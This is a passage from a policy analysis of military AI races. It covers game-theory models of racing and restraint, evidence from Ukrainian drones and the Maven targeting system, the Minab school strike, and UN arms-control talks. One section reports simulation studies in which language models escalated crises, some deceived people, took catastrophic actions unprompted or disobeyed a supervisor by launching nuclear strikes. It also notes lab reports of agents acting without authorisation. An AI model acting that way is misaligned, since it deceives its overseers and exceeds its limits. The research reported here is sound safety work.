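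The strongest version of the claim was about accountability, where the difference remains large. An American company, Anthropic, refused a government demand, sued and won one of its two cases. Auditors published unflattering findings about the Pentagon while it was fighting a war. So far, though, these checks have done more to expose problems than to prevent them. The Pentagon can still exclude Anthropic, and by late October it had not acted on the GAO's recommendations about responsible AI, although it had agreed with them. War on the Rocks adds that the administration has sometimes denied that Congress can limit its power over defence or has refused to follow Congress's directions, so even a law that set guardrails might not restrain it.

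Supporters of "any lawful use" can reply that removing a company's restrictions doesn't make the country less moral, because elected governments should decide what their armed forces may do. This is a serious argument, and many people who dislike autonomous weapons would hesitate to let a software company set military policy. But without company restrictions, limits on military use depend more on the law, and American law currently contains few specific limits on autonomous weapons. A company that wanted a person to approve each strike would have to persuade Congress to require it or stop selling to the Pentagon.

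## What models of races say about risk

The earlier comparison of expected costs treated China's behaviour as fixed, but Beijing may cut its own testing if Washington does. Game theory studies decisions like these, whose results depend on what others decide. Its models can show which facts would make haste or caution the better choice, though they can't measure how dangerous military AI is.

### A prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt

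*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study for RAND, models two countries racing to build AI that could replace human thinking in most work. Each country chooses to develop it carefully or to hurry. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of finishing first. A country that hurries alone has a better chance, but if either hurries, both face the extra danger.

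Suppose first place is worth 12, second place is worth 2, and hurrying alone gives an 80% chance of coming first. The extra danger costs each country 2. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Danger costs 2 | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 7, B: 7 | A: 2, B: 8 |
| **A hurries** | A: 8, B: 2 | A: 5, B: 5 |

A does better by hurrying whether B is careful (8 instead of 7) or hurries (5 instead of 2). The same is true for B, so both hurry and get 5, although both would have gotten 7 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The earlier example in which both sides skipped their tests is another.

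Now suppose the danger costs 4, and nothing else changes:

| Danger costs 4 | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A: 7, B: 7 | A: 0, B: 6 |
| **A hurries** | A: 6, B: 0 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A should still hurry if B hurries, but A now does better by being careful if B is careful too. This is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who suspects the other is chasing hares should chase one too.

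How sure must A be that B will be careful? Call the probability p. Being careful gives A an average of 7p, and hurrying gives it 6p + 3(1 − p), or 3 + 3p. The two are equal when p is 0.75, so A should be careful only if it is more than 75% sure of B. The general rule in this model is:

**confidence needed = gain from hurrying alone ÷ shared cost of the danger**

The gain here is 3, because hurrying alone raises the chance of coming first by 30 percentage points and first place is worth 10 more than second. If the loss from the danger were 8, A would need to be only 37.5% sure. If that loss were less than 3, no amount of confidence would be enough, and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma again.

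In a stag hunt, the claim of unequal constraints matters a great deal. An American official who thinks there is only a 50% chance that China will be careful should hurry when the danger lowers payoffs by 4, even if he would much prefer both countries to be careful. A Chinese official who has read Hegseth's memo could reason the same way about the United States.

Writers disagree about which game describes AI. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, presents a defence minister's decision about autonomous strike drones as a prisoner's dilemma but the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", much the same as a stag hunt. In their view, anyone who thinks superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage should also expect the race for it to be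 extremely dangerous, so states that want to survive should prefer mutual restraint. The two tables show that changing one number can turn one game into the other.

### When a bigger disaster doesn't deter anyone

Even a terrible danger may not make everyone careful. Suppose the disaster in the stag hunt takes away 400 points instead of 4, and A is certain that B will hurry. A gets −396 by being careful and −393 by hurrying. Hurrying is still better by the same 3 points, because A suffers the disaster either way.

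*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) models a country's decision whether to deploy a dangerous AI before its rival does. The harm from a shared disaster counts equally against deploying first and against waiting, so it does not affect the decision. Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country can preserve the peace by holding its fire, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive.

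The result depends on assuming that waiting doesn't make a disaster less likely, because the rival will deploy its own system and be just as likely to cause one. That assumption might be right late in a race. Tan says that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins, whereas he describes a race already under way.

Tan also considers what happens if a country thinks its rival is less careful. Suppose a disaster would do 100 points of harm, and American officials put its probability at 10% if the United States deploys first and 20% if China does. By their estimate, going first reduces the expected harm by 10 points. Tan calls this extra reason to go first a "saviour premium". Chinese officials could believe the reverse and also hurry. In this model, a country that believes its rival is reckless can see haste as a safety measure, even when that belief is wrong.

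### *Racing to the Precipice*

Real governments can choose something between full care and none. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, allow for this in a model of several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. It has five variables:

- **x** is a team's capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
- **µ** measures how much capability matters. When it is small, cutting corners helps a team more than skill does.
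- **s** is the team's level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- **e** is enmity, from 0 (the team doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- **n** is the number of teams.

The team with the highest x − s wins, so safety slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's works, and 0 if there is a disaster.

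Suppose two teams don't know anyone's capability, even their own. If one cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it already had a 50% chance of winning, so the cut also lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ/(2e). At that point neither team can do better by changing only its own choice, which game theorists call an equilibrium.

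The formulas change when the teams know more. The percentages below follow from the model's equilibria for two teams, and Δ is the gap between their capabilities:

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Disaster risk if e = 1, µ = 1 | If e = 0.5, µ = 1 | If e = 1, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(2e) | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | x/(e + 1) | 67% | 56% | 33% |
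| Both teams' | Δ/e | 67% | 42% | 42% |

Less enmity and a larger µ each make the race safer in every row. More teams usually make it more dangerous. With five teams instead of two, the 50% in the table becomes 80%. The exception is when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

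Surprisingly, the race is safest when neither side knows how far ahead or behind it is. A leader who knows that its rival is close behind has to cut safety to stay in front. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of 1, it can choose complete safety and still stay in front. This partly supports Aschenbrenner's argument for a healthy lead, provided the leader uses it for safety.

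### Whether it helps to know how far the rival has got

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins, however narrow its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allow for luck. In their model, a state whose score is higher by k wins with this probability:

**1 / (1 + exp(−m × k))**

Here exp is the exponential function and m is the race's decisiveness, meaning how reliably a small lead brings victory. A state that leads by 0.2 has a 55% chance of winning if m is 1, 77% if m is 6, and 98% if m is 20.

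More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners on safety does more to raise a state's chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness helps. When states can see each other's capabilities, those that are far apart cut safety less, but those that are close together cut it more to get ahead. Openness increases the overall risk only when decisiveness, m, is above a critical value, which was about 6 in the model's main example.

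Hegseth in effect claimed that m is high when he wrote that military AI is a race "and therefore speed wins". Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that unfounded hype about rapid, certain progress can make states take needless risks.

They illustrate their argument with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. Nobody could tell whether extra effort would bring success, and American, German and Soviet scientists went on publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans and British were much more confident that a bomb would work, and American spending soared. The scientists later went ahead with the first test despite Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The example fits the model, but the United States was also at war by 1942, which is a simpler explanation for the hurry.

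Military AI probably resembles the case in which each state knows its own capability but not its rival's, since an enemy's software is hard to observe. In that case, the states that think they are weak take the biggest risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the missile gap this way. They say Khrushchev boasted to persuade Washington that it was too far behind to compete, but because Washington couldn't check his claims, it hurried instead.

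Secrecy can also prevent a race. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without setting off a race, because its rivals didn't know how far behind they were. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that, in a model by Fudenberg and Koh, rivals have more difficulty sustaining a moderate pace when capabilities are hidden. So more openness could help two countries that are trying to hold back, but make things worse for two that are racing for the same prize.

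### When pausing is in a country's own interest

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a disaster is no worse than a victory by the bitterest possible rival. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) allow for worse disasters and ask when a selfish state would stop developing superintelligence. Two states each choose to pause or race, and a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe. Each state values its own safe win at 1, its rival's safe win at 1 − W, and a catastrophe at −C. W, the winner's advantage, ranges from 0 to 1, and C can be much more than 1.

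If its rival pauses, a state should pause too when:

**C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−B)) / (1 − s) − 1**

P is the state's chance of winning if both pause, s is the safety level of a state that races (0.85), and B is how much racing raises the state's chance of winning. The state should pause if a catastrophe would be bad enough to outweigh the better chance of supremacy from racing.

If its rival races, the state needs a stronger reason to pause:

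**C ≥ sW(1 − P)(exp(B) − 1) / (1 − s) − 1**

For two equally capable states, a winner who takes everything, and little uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, the two conditions give these results:

| Cost of a catastrophe, if a safe win is worth 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the rival does, as in a stag hunt |
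| Above about 8.9 | Pause, even if the rival races |

The prospect of a large enough catastrophe can therefore stop a state from racing even when its rival won't stop, which was impossible in Tan's model. Only the winner's system is dangerous in this model, so a state that pauses might still win and prevent the catastrophe. So whether an enormous danger will restrain governments depends partly on whether one government's caution would reduce the danger.

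Doubling the uncertainty lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because states are less willing to gamble on a race they may be unable to win. Being ahead also makes pausing more attractive, so a state with a comfortable lead may pause while its rival, which has less to lose, keeps racing.

Human extinction would presumably be more than 8.9 times as bad as supremacy is good, but governments act on what they believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived danger is rising, and point to experts' warnings, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the new AI safety institutes. This is weak evidence of what the deciding officials believe, and the researchers accept that competition still dominates. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of them belong to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists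 agree that it is safe.

### If the advantage is gradual

These models mostly assume a single prize and a disaster that harms everyone. Those assumptions fit a race to superintelligence, which Rendall and colleagues distinguish from the "narrow AI" that most research on AI and war has studied. They poorly describe a contest in drones or targeting software. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect little corner-cutting on a new fighter jet or tank, even between bitter rivals, because a country loses only a little by coming second.

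In the prisoner's dilemma above, first place was worth 12 and second place 2. If they are worth 8 and 6 instead, the gain from hurrying alone falls from 3 to 0.6. The loss from the danger is still 2, but the game is now a stag hunt, and A should be careful if it is at least 30% sure that B will be. Similarly, if W is 0.3 instead of 1 in the moratorium model, a state should pause whenever its rival does, and even against a racing rival if the loss from a catastrophe would be more than about 2.

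A gradual contest also gives each side many chances to respond. Abraham and colleagues show that both countries can stay careful if each threatens to rush permanently once the other rushes. This works if both value the future enough, if they do better in the long run when both are careful than when both rush, and if each can detect when the other starts rushing.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) takes a different view of gradual competition, defining a country's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows progress, doing more of it makes a country less secure, however slowly the technology advances, so both countries do as little as they can. But this definition leaves out accidents. A gradual advantage makes caution more attractive only if governments consider the harm from failures, and many may not fully consider it during a war.

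### If the failures fall on the side that hurried

So far both countries have paid for one country's haste. Suppose instead that only a country that hurries pays, as when its drones attack its own troops or its targeting software fails in battle. First place is again worth 12, second place 2, and a failure costs 4:

| Only the country that hurries pays 4 | B is careful | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
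| **A is careful** | A: 7, B: 7 | A: 4, B: 6 |
| **A hurries** | A: 6, B: 4 | A: 3, B: 3 |

A now does better by being careful whatever B does (7 instead of 6, or 4 instead of 3), so it doesn't need to trust B. The best American choice would then not depend on whether China is careful. That would also be true if failures took away only 2 points, except that both countries should then hurry. Being careful is the better choice if failures take away more than the 3 points that hurrying gains.

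People may not respond to such risks as neatly as the models predict. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2026) describes a race game in which a player moves forward 1 step safely or 1.5 steps unsafely in each round. The leader at the end wins a large prize. Only the winner can be punished for unsafe moves, by losing everything, and the chance of this rises with the number of unsafe moves. A winner who was unsafe in every round has a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of losing everything, depending on the version of the game.

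In theory, the most common strategy changes as this risk rises. At 10%, it is to always play unsafe. At 60%, it is to start unsafe and then copy the opponent, and at 90%, to start safe and then copy. But when Domingos and Han ran the game with people, they found no clear difference between the 60% and 90% versions. Unsafe choices were linked instead to what the opponent had just done, who was ahead, and how the player had started. The researchers had not planned those comparisons, so the results are only suggestive, but they fit the worry that governments pay more attention to their rivals than to the danger.

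Military AI can fail in ways that resemble each of these games. When a system hits its own side, or soldiers stop trusting it, the country that hurried suffers most of the harm, so it has a selfish reason to test its systems no matter what its rival does. If an automated response turns a false alarm into a war, both countries suffer, so each one's reason for caution depends much more on what it expects the other to do. When a drone kills an enemy's civilians, the government that sent it may not count the deaths as a loss. It would then have no reason to slow down under any of these models, and any restraint would have to come from its own scruples or from somebody able to hold it to account.

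## What fast fielding has gained and what it has cost

We can't learn from theory how much a country gains by fielding military AI early, or how often hurried systems fail. The evidence of gains comes mostly from Ukraine's drones and from Maven, the American targeting software. People who built, bought or used those systems supplied most of it. The evidence of harm is mostly older and concerns machines with little or no AI, apart from one terrible case in the war with Iran.

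### AI guidance on Ukraine's drones

Most attacks by Ukraine's small, cheap drones fail. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, AI guidance raises the share that succeed from around 10–20% to around 70–80%. The software steers only the last stretch, after a pilot has flown the drone towards the target, found it on the video feed and locked on. Russian units often protect valuable equipment with jammers that cut the pilot's radio link within 200 to 300 metres, but a drone that has already locked on no longer needs the link. The software also avoids the signal delay of two or three seconds that makes a moving truck hard for a pilot to hit.

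If these figures are right, the benefit is large. A unit needs almost seven drones on average for each hit at a 15% success rate, but fewer than one and a half at 75%. One Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told CSIS that its guidance module costs about $50 to $100. Soldiers can usually learn to use such systems within a day.

The figures come from interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. Several people from different military organisations and companies agreed on them, so they don't rest on a single firm's advertising. But nobody seems to have published a trial in which similar pilots attacked similar targets with and without the software. The gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Highly skilled pilots succeed 30–50% of the time without the software, which roughly doubles their rate. A "success" can also include hitting a tank away from its weakest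 point, which may disable it without destroying it. But a module this cheap would probably be worth buying even if the true gain were a quarter of what the interviewees claimed.

This is better evidence for fielding useful systems early than for tolerating dangerous errors. A person still chooses the target, so a software failure is more likely to waste a drone than to start an unintended attack. Even in wartime, the technology spread slowly. The Institute for the Study of War (2025) dates both armies' growing focus on drones with machine vision to at least mid-2023. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 percent of the nearly two million drones it built that year.

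### Learning from the front

The American company Skydio designed its X2 drone to US military requirements from the early 2010s, when American forces faced little jamming. In Ukraine in 2022, Russian jammers disrupted the drone's communications, which damaged Skydio's reputation. The company's staff then visited Ukraine more than 30 times in about two years and used those visits to develop a model that can resist jamming and fly without GPS. This is Skydio's own account, but it is easier to believe because it includes an embarrassing failure. The case supports Hegseth's complaint about slow procurement, because a drone built to official requirements was out of date by the time it was used in a war.

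Another American company, Shield AI, learned quickly without skipping tests. It sent Ukraine a few V-BAT reconnaissance drones in the summer of 2024, and later that year it flew one at a test range against seven powerful jammers. Ukrainian forces then flew a V-BAT about 95 kilometres into contested territory, where it found a Russian air-defence battery and sent back the coordinates for a successful strike. Both trials took place within a few months, and they probably helped persuade Ukraine, which later ordered more than 200 V-BATs.

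Fielding a system early gains little if the army doesn't keep updating it. Russian troops keep changing their camouflage and decoys, so Ukrainian engineers have to keep retraining the software that recognises targets. CSIS found that an enemy can copy a drone's hardware within weeks, although encryption makes the software much harder to copy.

Kempkey and colleagues argue that shortages and time pressure may lead countries at war to deploy AI they can't reliably control. They call this plausible but highly conditional, because it depends on how much speed and capability an army would have to give up to get a safer system.

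### Twenty people instead of two thousand

The best-documented staff saving comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) reports that the corps's targeting cell, with about 20 people using Maven, matched the performance of a cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one development exercise. The team was independent of the contractors, but the comparison is between a real war and exercises in which soldiers fired at practice targets with no civilians living nearby.

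Maven was also not rushed. The Pentagon began the project in 2017, and the corps improved the software in 90-day cycles tied to regular exercises. The exercises progressed from simple simulations to live fire, and testers worked alongside soldiers and developers. When soldiers noticed that changing weather was making an algorithm less accurate, they worked with the developers to improve it. Probasco describes fast development that depended on frequent testing.

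Claims about Maven's effect in real operations have weaker support. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* collects several, including one from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*:

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before | CSIS's analysts |
| Language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition | An unnamed intelligence official quoted by Manson |
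| Analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it | Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director |
| Staff can do in one system what used to take eight or nine | Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief |

Most of these people know Maven well, but some have a stake in its success. All four claims are about speed or effort rather than how often the targets were right. The Government Accountability Office found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework for guiding the wider command network that Maven serves and had not set out how to track the network's progress.

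A faster targeting process makes more mistakes per day unless its accuracy also improves. Suppose one target in every thousand is wrong (an invented figure). An air force that strikes 100 targets a day would make a mistake about once every ten days. At 1,000 targets a day, it would make about one every day, and it would have to cut its error rate to one in 10,000 to return to one every ten days. Army leaders hope that Maven will eventually help units make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

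A mistake on the first day of the war with Iran casts doubt on CSIS analysts' view that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The fullest account is *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times and based largely on interviews with unnamed officials. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. By 2017 walls separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a soccer pitch and play markings. One American analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.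 The site went into Maven still labeled as military.

The evidence that American missiles hit the school is strong, although the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility. In March, the New York Times reported that a preliminary Pentagon inquiry had found the United States at fault. Sources told the Washington Post much the same and said an intelligence error was probably the cause (carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, weapons analysts identified fragments at the site as parts of a Tomahawk missile, which Iran does not have.

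AI's role is less clear. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to detect outdated or inconsistent intelligence. The officials didn't know why. Palantir said that it isn't responsible for finding flaws in the underlying intelligence and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, Palantir added a feature meant to detect such flaws, and a person familiar with the work said the feature had already found some anomalies.

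Other unnamed sources put more of the blame on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* pointed out that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. But according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency", and that these warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. These accounts could all be partly true if the software warned that the information was old but not that the building had become a school.

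UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report isn't binding, and the White House dismissed the body that received it. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions. Neither conclusion depends on whether AI was at fault, because the law requires an attacker to check the target regardless of what software it uses.

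The Pentagon's report on the Iran school strike could settle some of these questions. In October, The Straits Times reported in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months, but that officials wanted to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. Draft defence bills in both chambers of Congress would push the Pentagon to release it.

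If the officials who spoke to Bloomberg are right, haste contributed to the deaths, mainly haste in planning the attack. The administration's demand for an overwhelming first strike shortened the time for finalising targets. Maven helped staff do in minutes much of the preparation that had once taken hours, which may have left less time for somebody to notice the mistake. The error in the database was years old, and the Pentagon had been developing Maven for nine years, so it wasn't sending untested software to war.

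But the Pentagon had rapidly expanded its use of Maven while cutting the staff who try to prevent civilian deaths. Hegseth cut several of their teams by about 90%, and the team at Central Command, which ran the attack, went from ten people to one. None of these specialists reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and nobody knows whether one would have caught the error.

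### Older accidents

In the V-22 Osprey programme, haste was more clearly a cause. The programme skipped 70 tests of vortex ring state under schedule pressure. In this state, an aircraft with rotors loses lift by descending too steeply into its own turbulent air. Vortex ring state caused the crash of April 2000, which killed 19 service members, though we can't be sure that the tests would have prevented it. Four crashes during the V-22's development killed 30 people in all, according to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, and the Pentagon continued the programme.

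The case is weaker evidence about rushing AI to stay ahead of China, because the deadline was budgetary and the aircraft's problem was aerodynamic.

The Patriot air-defence system is closer to military AI because it can identify and fire at targets automatically. In March 2003, a Patriot battery mistook a British jet for an incoming missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. Ten days later, another battery shot down an American Navy jet and killed its pilot. Patriot had been in service for almost two decades, so rushed fielding wasn't the cause. The Defense Science Board later found that the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones had performed poorly in many training exercises, and that no one had fixed it properly. More testing would not have helped much if the Army had again failed to act on the results.

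The Replicator drone programme is a better test of the effects of haste because it had a two-year deadline. In August 2025, Reuters reported failures in Navy tests of drone boats, a type of weapon that Replicator was meant to supply. In one test off California, a drone boat stalled and another ran into it. In another test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the towing boat, throwing that boat's captain into the water. Reuters' source blamed software failures and human error. The deadline may have contributed, but the public evidence doesn't establish that.

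Supporters of fast fielding could reasonably count these failures in their favour, because the Navy found the faults in tests rather than in a war. But urgency didn't produce the promised speed. By the August 2025 deadline, Replicator had reportedly delivered hundreds of drones instead of thousands.

### Language models in simulated crises

Frontier models could fail differently, by giving a leader bad advice during a crisis. Researchers have tested this by having models play governments in simulations. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two of the main studies. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. A model made the military or foreign-policy decisions for each simulated country. The models could choose actions ranging from trade agreements to cyberattacks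 and nuclear strikes, and a separate simulation generated the consequences.

All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. Peaceful actions were still more common than escalation, and violent or nuclear actions were rare, although most models took some. But in a nuclear crisis, a model that behaves sensibly 99 times out of 100 could still cause a catastrophe.

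The experiment didn't show whether people would have done any better. In another 2024 study, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly matched the experts' but differed significantly in particular actions. Telling a model that the people it was simulating were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to its choices. A model's answers can therefore be plausible on average but fail to change in response to information that should change them.

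The concern remains with newer models. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 models, including Claude 3.5, GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering. In the tests, some models deceived people or took catastrophic actions without being told to, and some disobeyed a supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Better reasoning didn't reduce these risks. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three more recent models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but did happen, and no model ever chose to give way to its opponent.

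These studies don't measure how likely AI is to start a war. A model may treat a written scenario as a story that needs a dramatic event. Most of the simulations also let models decide alone, whereas a real leader would have other advisers and could ignore the model. But AI systems have also disobeyed instructions outside simulations. In 2026, AI laboratories reported that some of their own agents did things they weren't authorised to do.

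The results are a reason to test models in the situations where armed forces plan to use them. A model that summarises documents well could still give reckless advice in a crisis. Hegseth's 30-day deadline makes such testing harder, because independent researchers would rarely have time to design, run and publish a study of a new model before the Pentagon began using it, and the studies available by then would usually cover its predecessor.

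### Whether it pays to be first

Being first to field a technology may matter less than using it well. Britain pioneered the aircraft carrier, but the American and Japanese navies became better at fighting with carriers. Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. An early lead lasts longer when rivals can't afford to copy the innovation or can't reorganise to use it.

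Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He thinks that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, help the countries that adopt them most widely, which aren't always the ones that invent them. Germany led in the new chemical industry in the late nineteenth century, but Ding argues that the United States pulled ahead economically, partly because it trained many more ordinary engineers who could use better machinery across the economy. If AI is similar, the number of competent users could matter more than who has the best model.

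Some historical evidence favours early adopters. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* reports that output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany between 1830 and 1890, while in Russia, which industrialised later, it grew by 7%. But those gains took 60 years to build up, so they don't justify skipping a three-month trial.

A short lead can still matter in an ongoing war, so the argument for being first is much stronger for a tool that meets an immediate need at the front than for software that a peacetime headquarters will use for years.

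Wide use of AI also doesn't mean good use, so a military that measures adoption by counting users can overstate its progress. Maven reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025, and CSIS, working from Palantir's claims about growth, estimates that it now has roughly 80,000. If the accounts of the Minab inquiry are right, some of those users misunderstood what the software would check.

### Failure rates

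The most useful evidence would be figures showing how often military AI systems fail after different amounts of testing, but none appear to have been published. To produce them, researchers would need to follow similar systems, some tested more than others, and count how often soldiers used them and how often they failed. Without such figures, nobody can say how many failures another three months of testing would prevent.

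Submarines are a rough analogy for military AI. According to *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, American submarines have an extremely low accident rate because of the Navy's strict safety procedures, while Soviet and Russian submarines have had a much higher rate. This suggests that armed forces can operate dangerous technology safely. But the two fleets also differ in funding, design and training, so the comparison can't show how much the procedures contributed.

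Field experience will not easily fill the gap. To be 95% confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, a military would need about 3,000 uses in a row without a failure. If the developer changes the software every month, some earlier uses may no longer count as evidence about the current version. Somebody also has to notice each failure. It is easy to see that a drone has missed a tank, but if a missile destroys a building that the database wrongly lists as military, the strike may look like a success until someone investigates.

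The benefits also need to be measured better. Ukraine could fit guidance modules to randomly chosen drones and compare their results with those of drones without the modules. This would be hard in a war, but it would take only a small share of the drones of an army that uses them by the million. The Pentagon could publish the share of Maven's identifications that later proved wrong, broken down by software version, without revealing any individual target. The Senate's draft rules would at least make the Pentagon collect reports of failures and near misses, which it would need to find out whether the systems it rushes into use fail more often.

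## Whether rivals can agree on limits

If governments had no choice but to race, they could not agree on any limit that required them to give something up. In 2019 the United States, China and Russia all accepted principles, drawn up in UN talks, under which people remain responsible for decisions to use weapons. None of the three has since accepted a binding limit on an AI weapon it wants, and two of them have worked to prevent such a limit.

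### What governments have signed

In February 2023 the United States published its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It asks governments to have senior officials oversee high-risk uses, to test systems throughout their service lives, and to be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. More than 50 governments have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It isn't binding, and it mostly repeats what Pentagon policies already called for.

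At a summit on military AI in The Hague in February 2023, about 60 governments endorsed a short call for responsible use. At another in Seoul in September 2024, 61 endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action". At a third in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present endorsed the final text.

The UN General Assembly also passed resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025. In November 2025, 156 states backed the latest one in the Assembly's disarmament committee and five opposed it.

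| Text | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague, February 2023 | Endorsed | Endorsed | Not invited |
| Political declaration, 2023 | Wrote it | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |
| UN resolution, 2023 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Not invited |
| UN committee vote, November 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against |
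| Final text, A Coruña, February 2026 | Did not endorse | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The United States changed its position most. It voted for the UN resolutions of 2023 and 2024, then joined Russia in opposing the next one. In the twelve months between the last two votes, the United States got a new president, but Chinese weapons did not suddenly become more threatening. This supports the view that restraint is partly a choice. However, these resolutions require so little of governments that opposing one is better evidence of a government's attitude than of its weapons.

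China's refusals are also hard to interpret. China did not endorse the Seoul text, which called for human control over the use of nuclear weapons, yet two months later Xi Jinping agreed to much the same idea with President Biden. He may have objected to other parts of the text, or to joining a group made up mostly of American allies.

### The Geneva talks of November 2026

The main talks on binding rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. In 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them widely. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a new rule.

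Before a week-long conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules on autonomous weapons, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The fullest account of what happened to that idea is by Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. He works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. By his account, the text shrank in stages:

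- Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028.
- During Friday night, the protocol became "an instrument containing binding and non-binding elements".
- At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the draft still told governments to "negotiate" and mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions".
- By 3.30 a.m., "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

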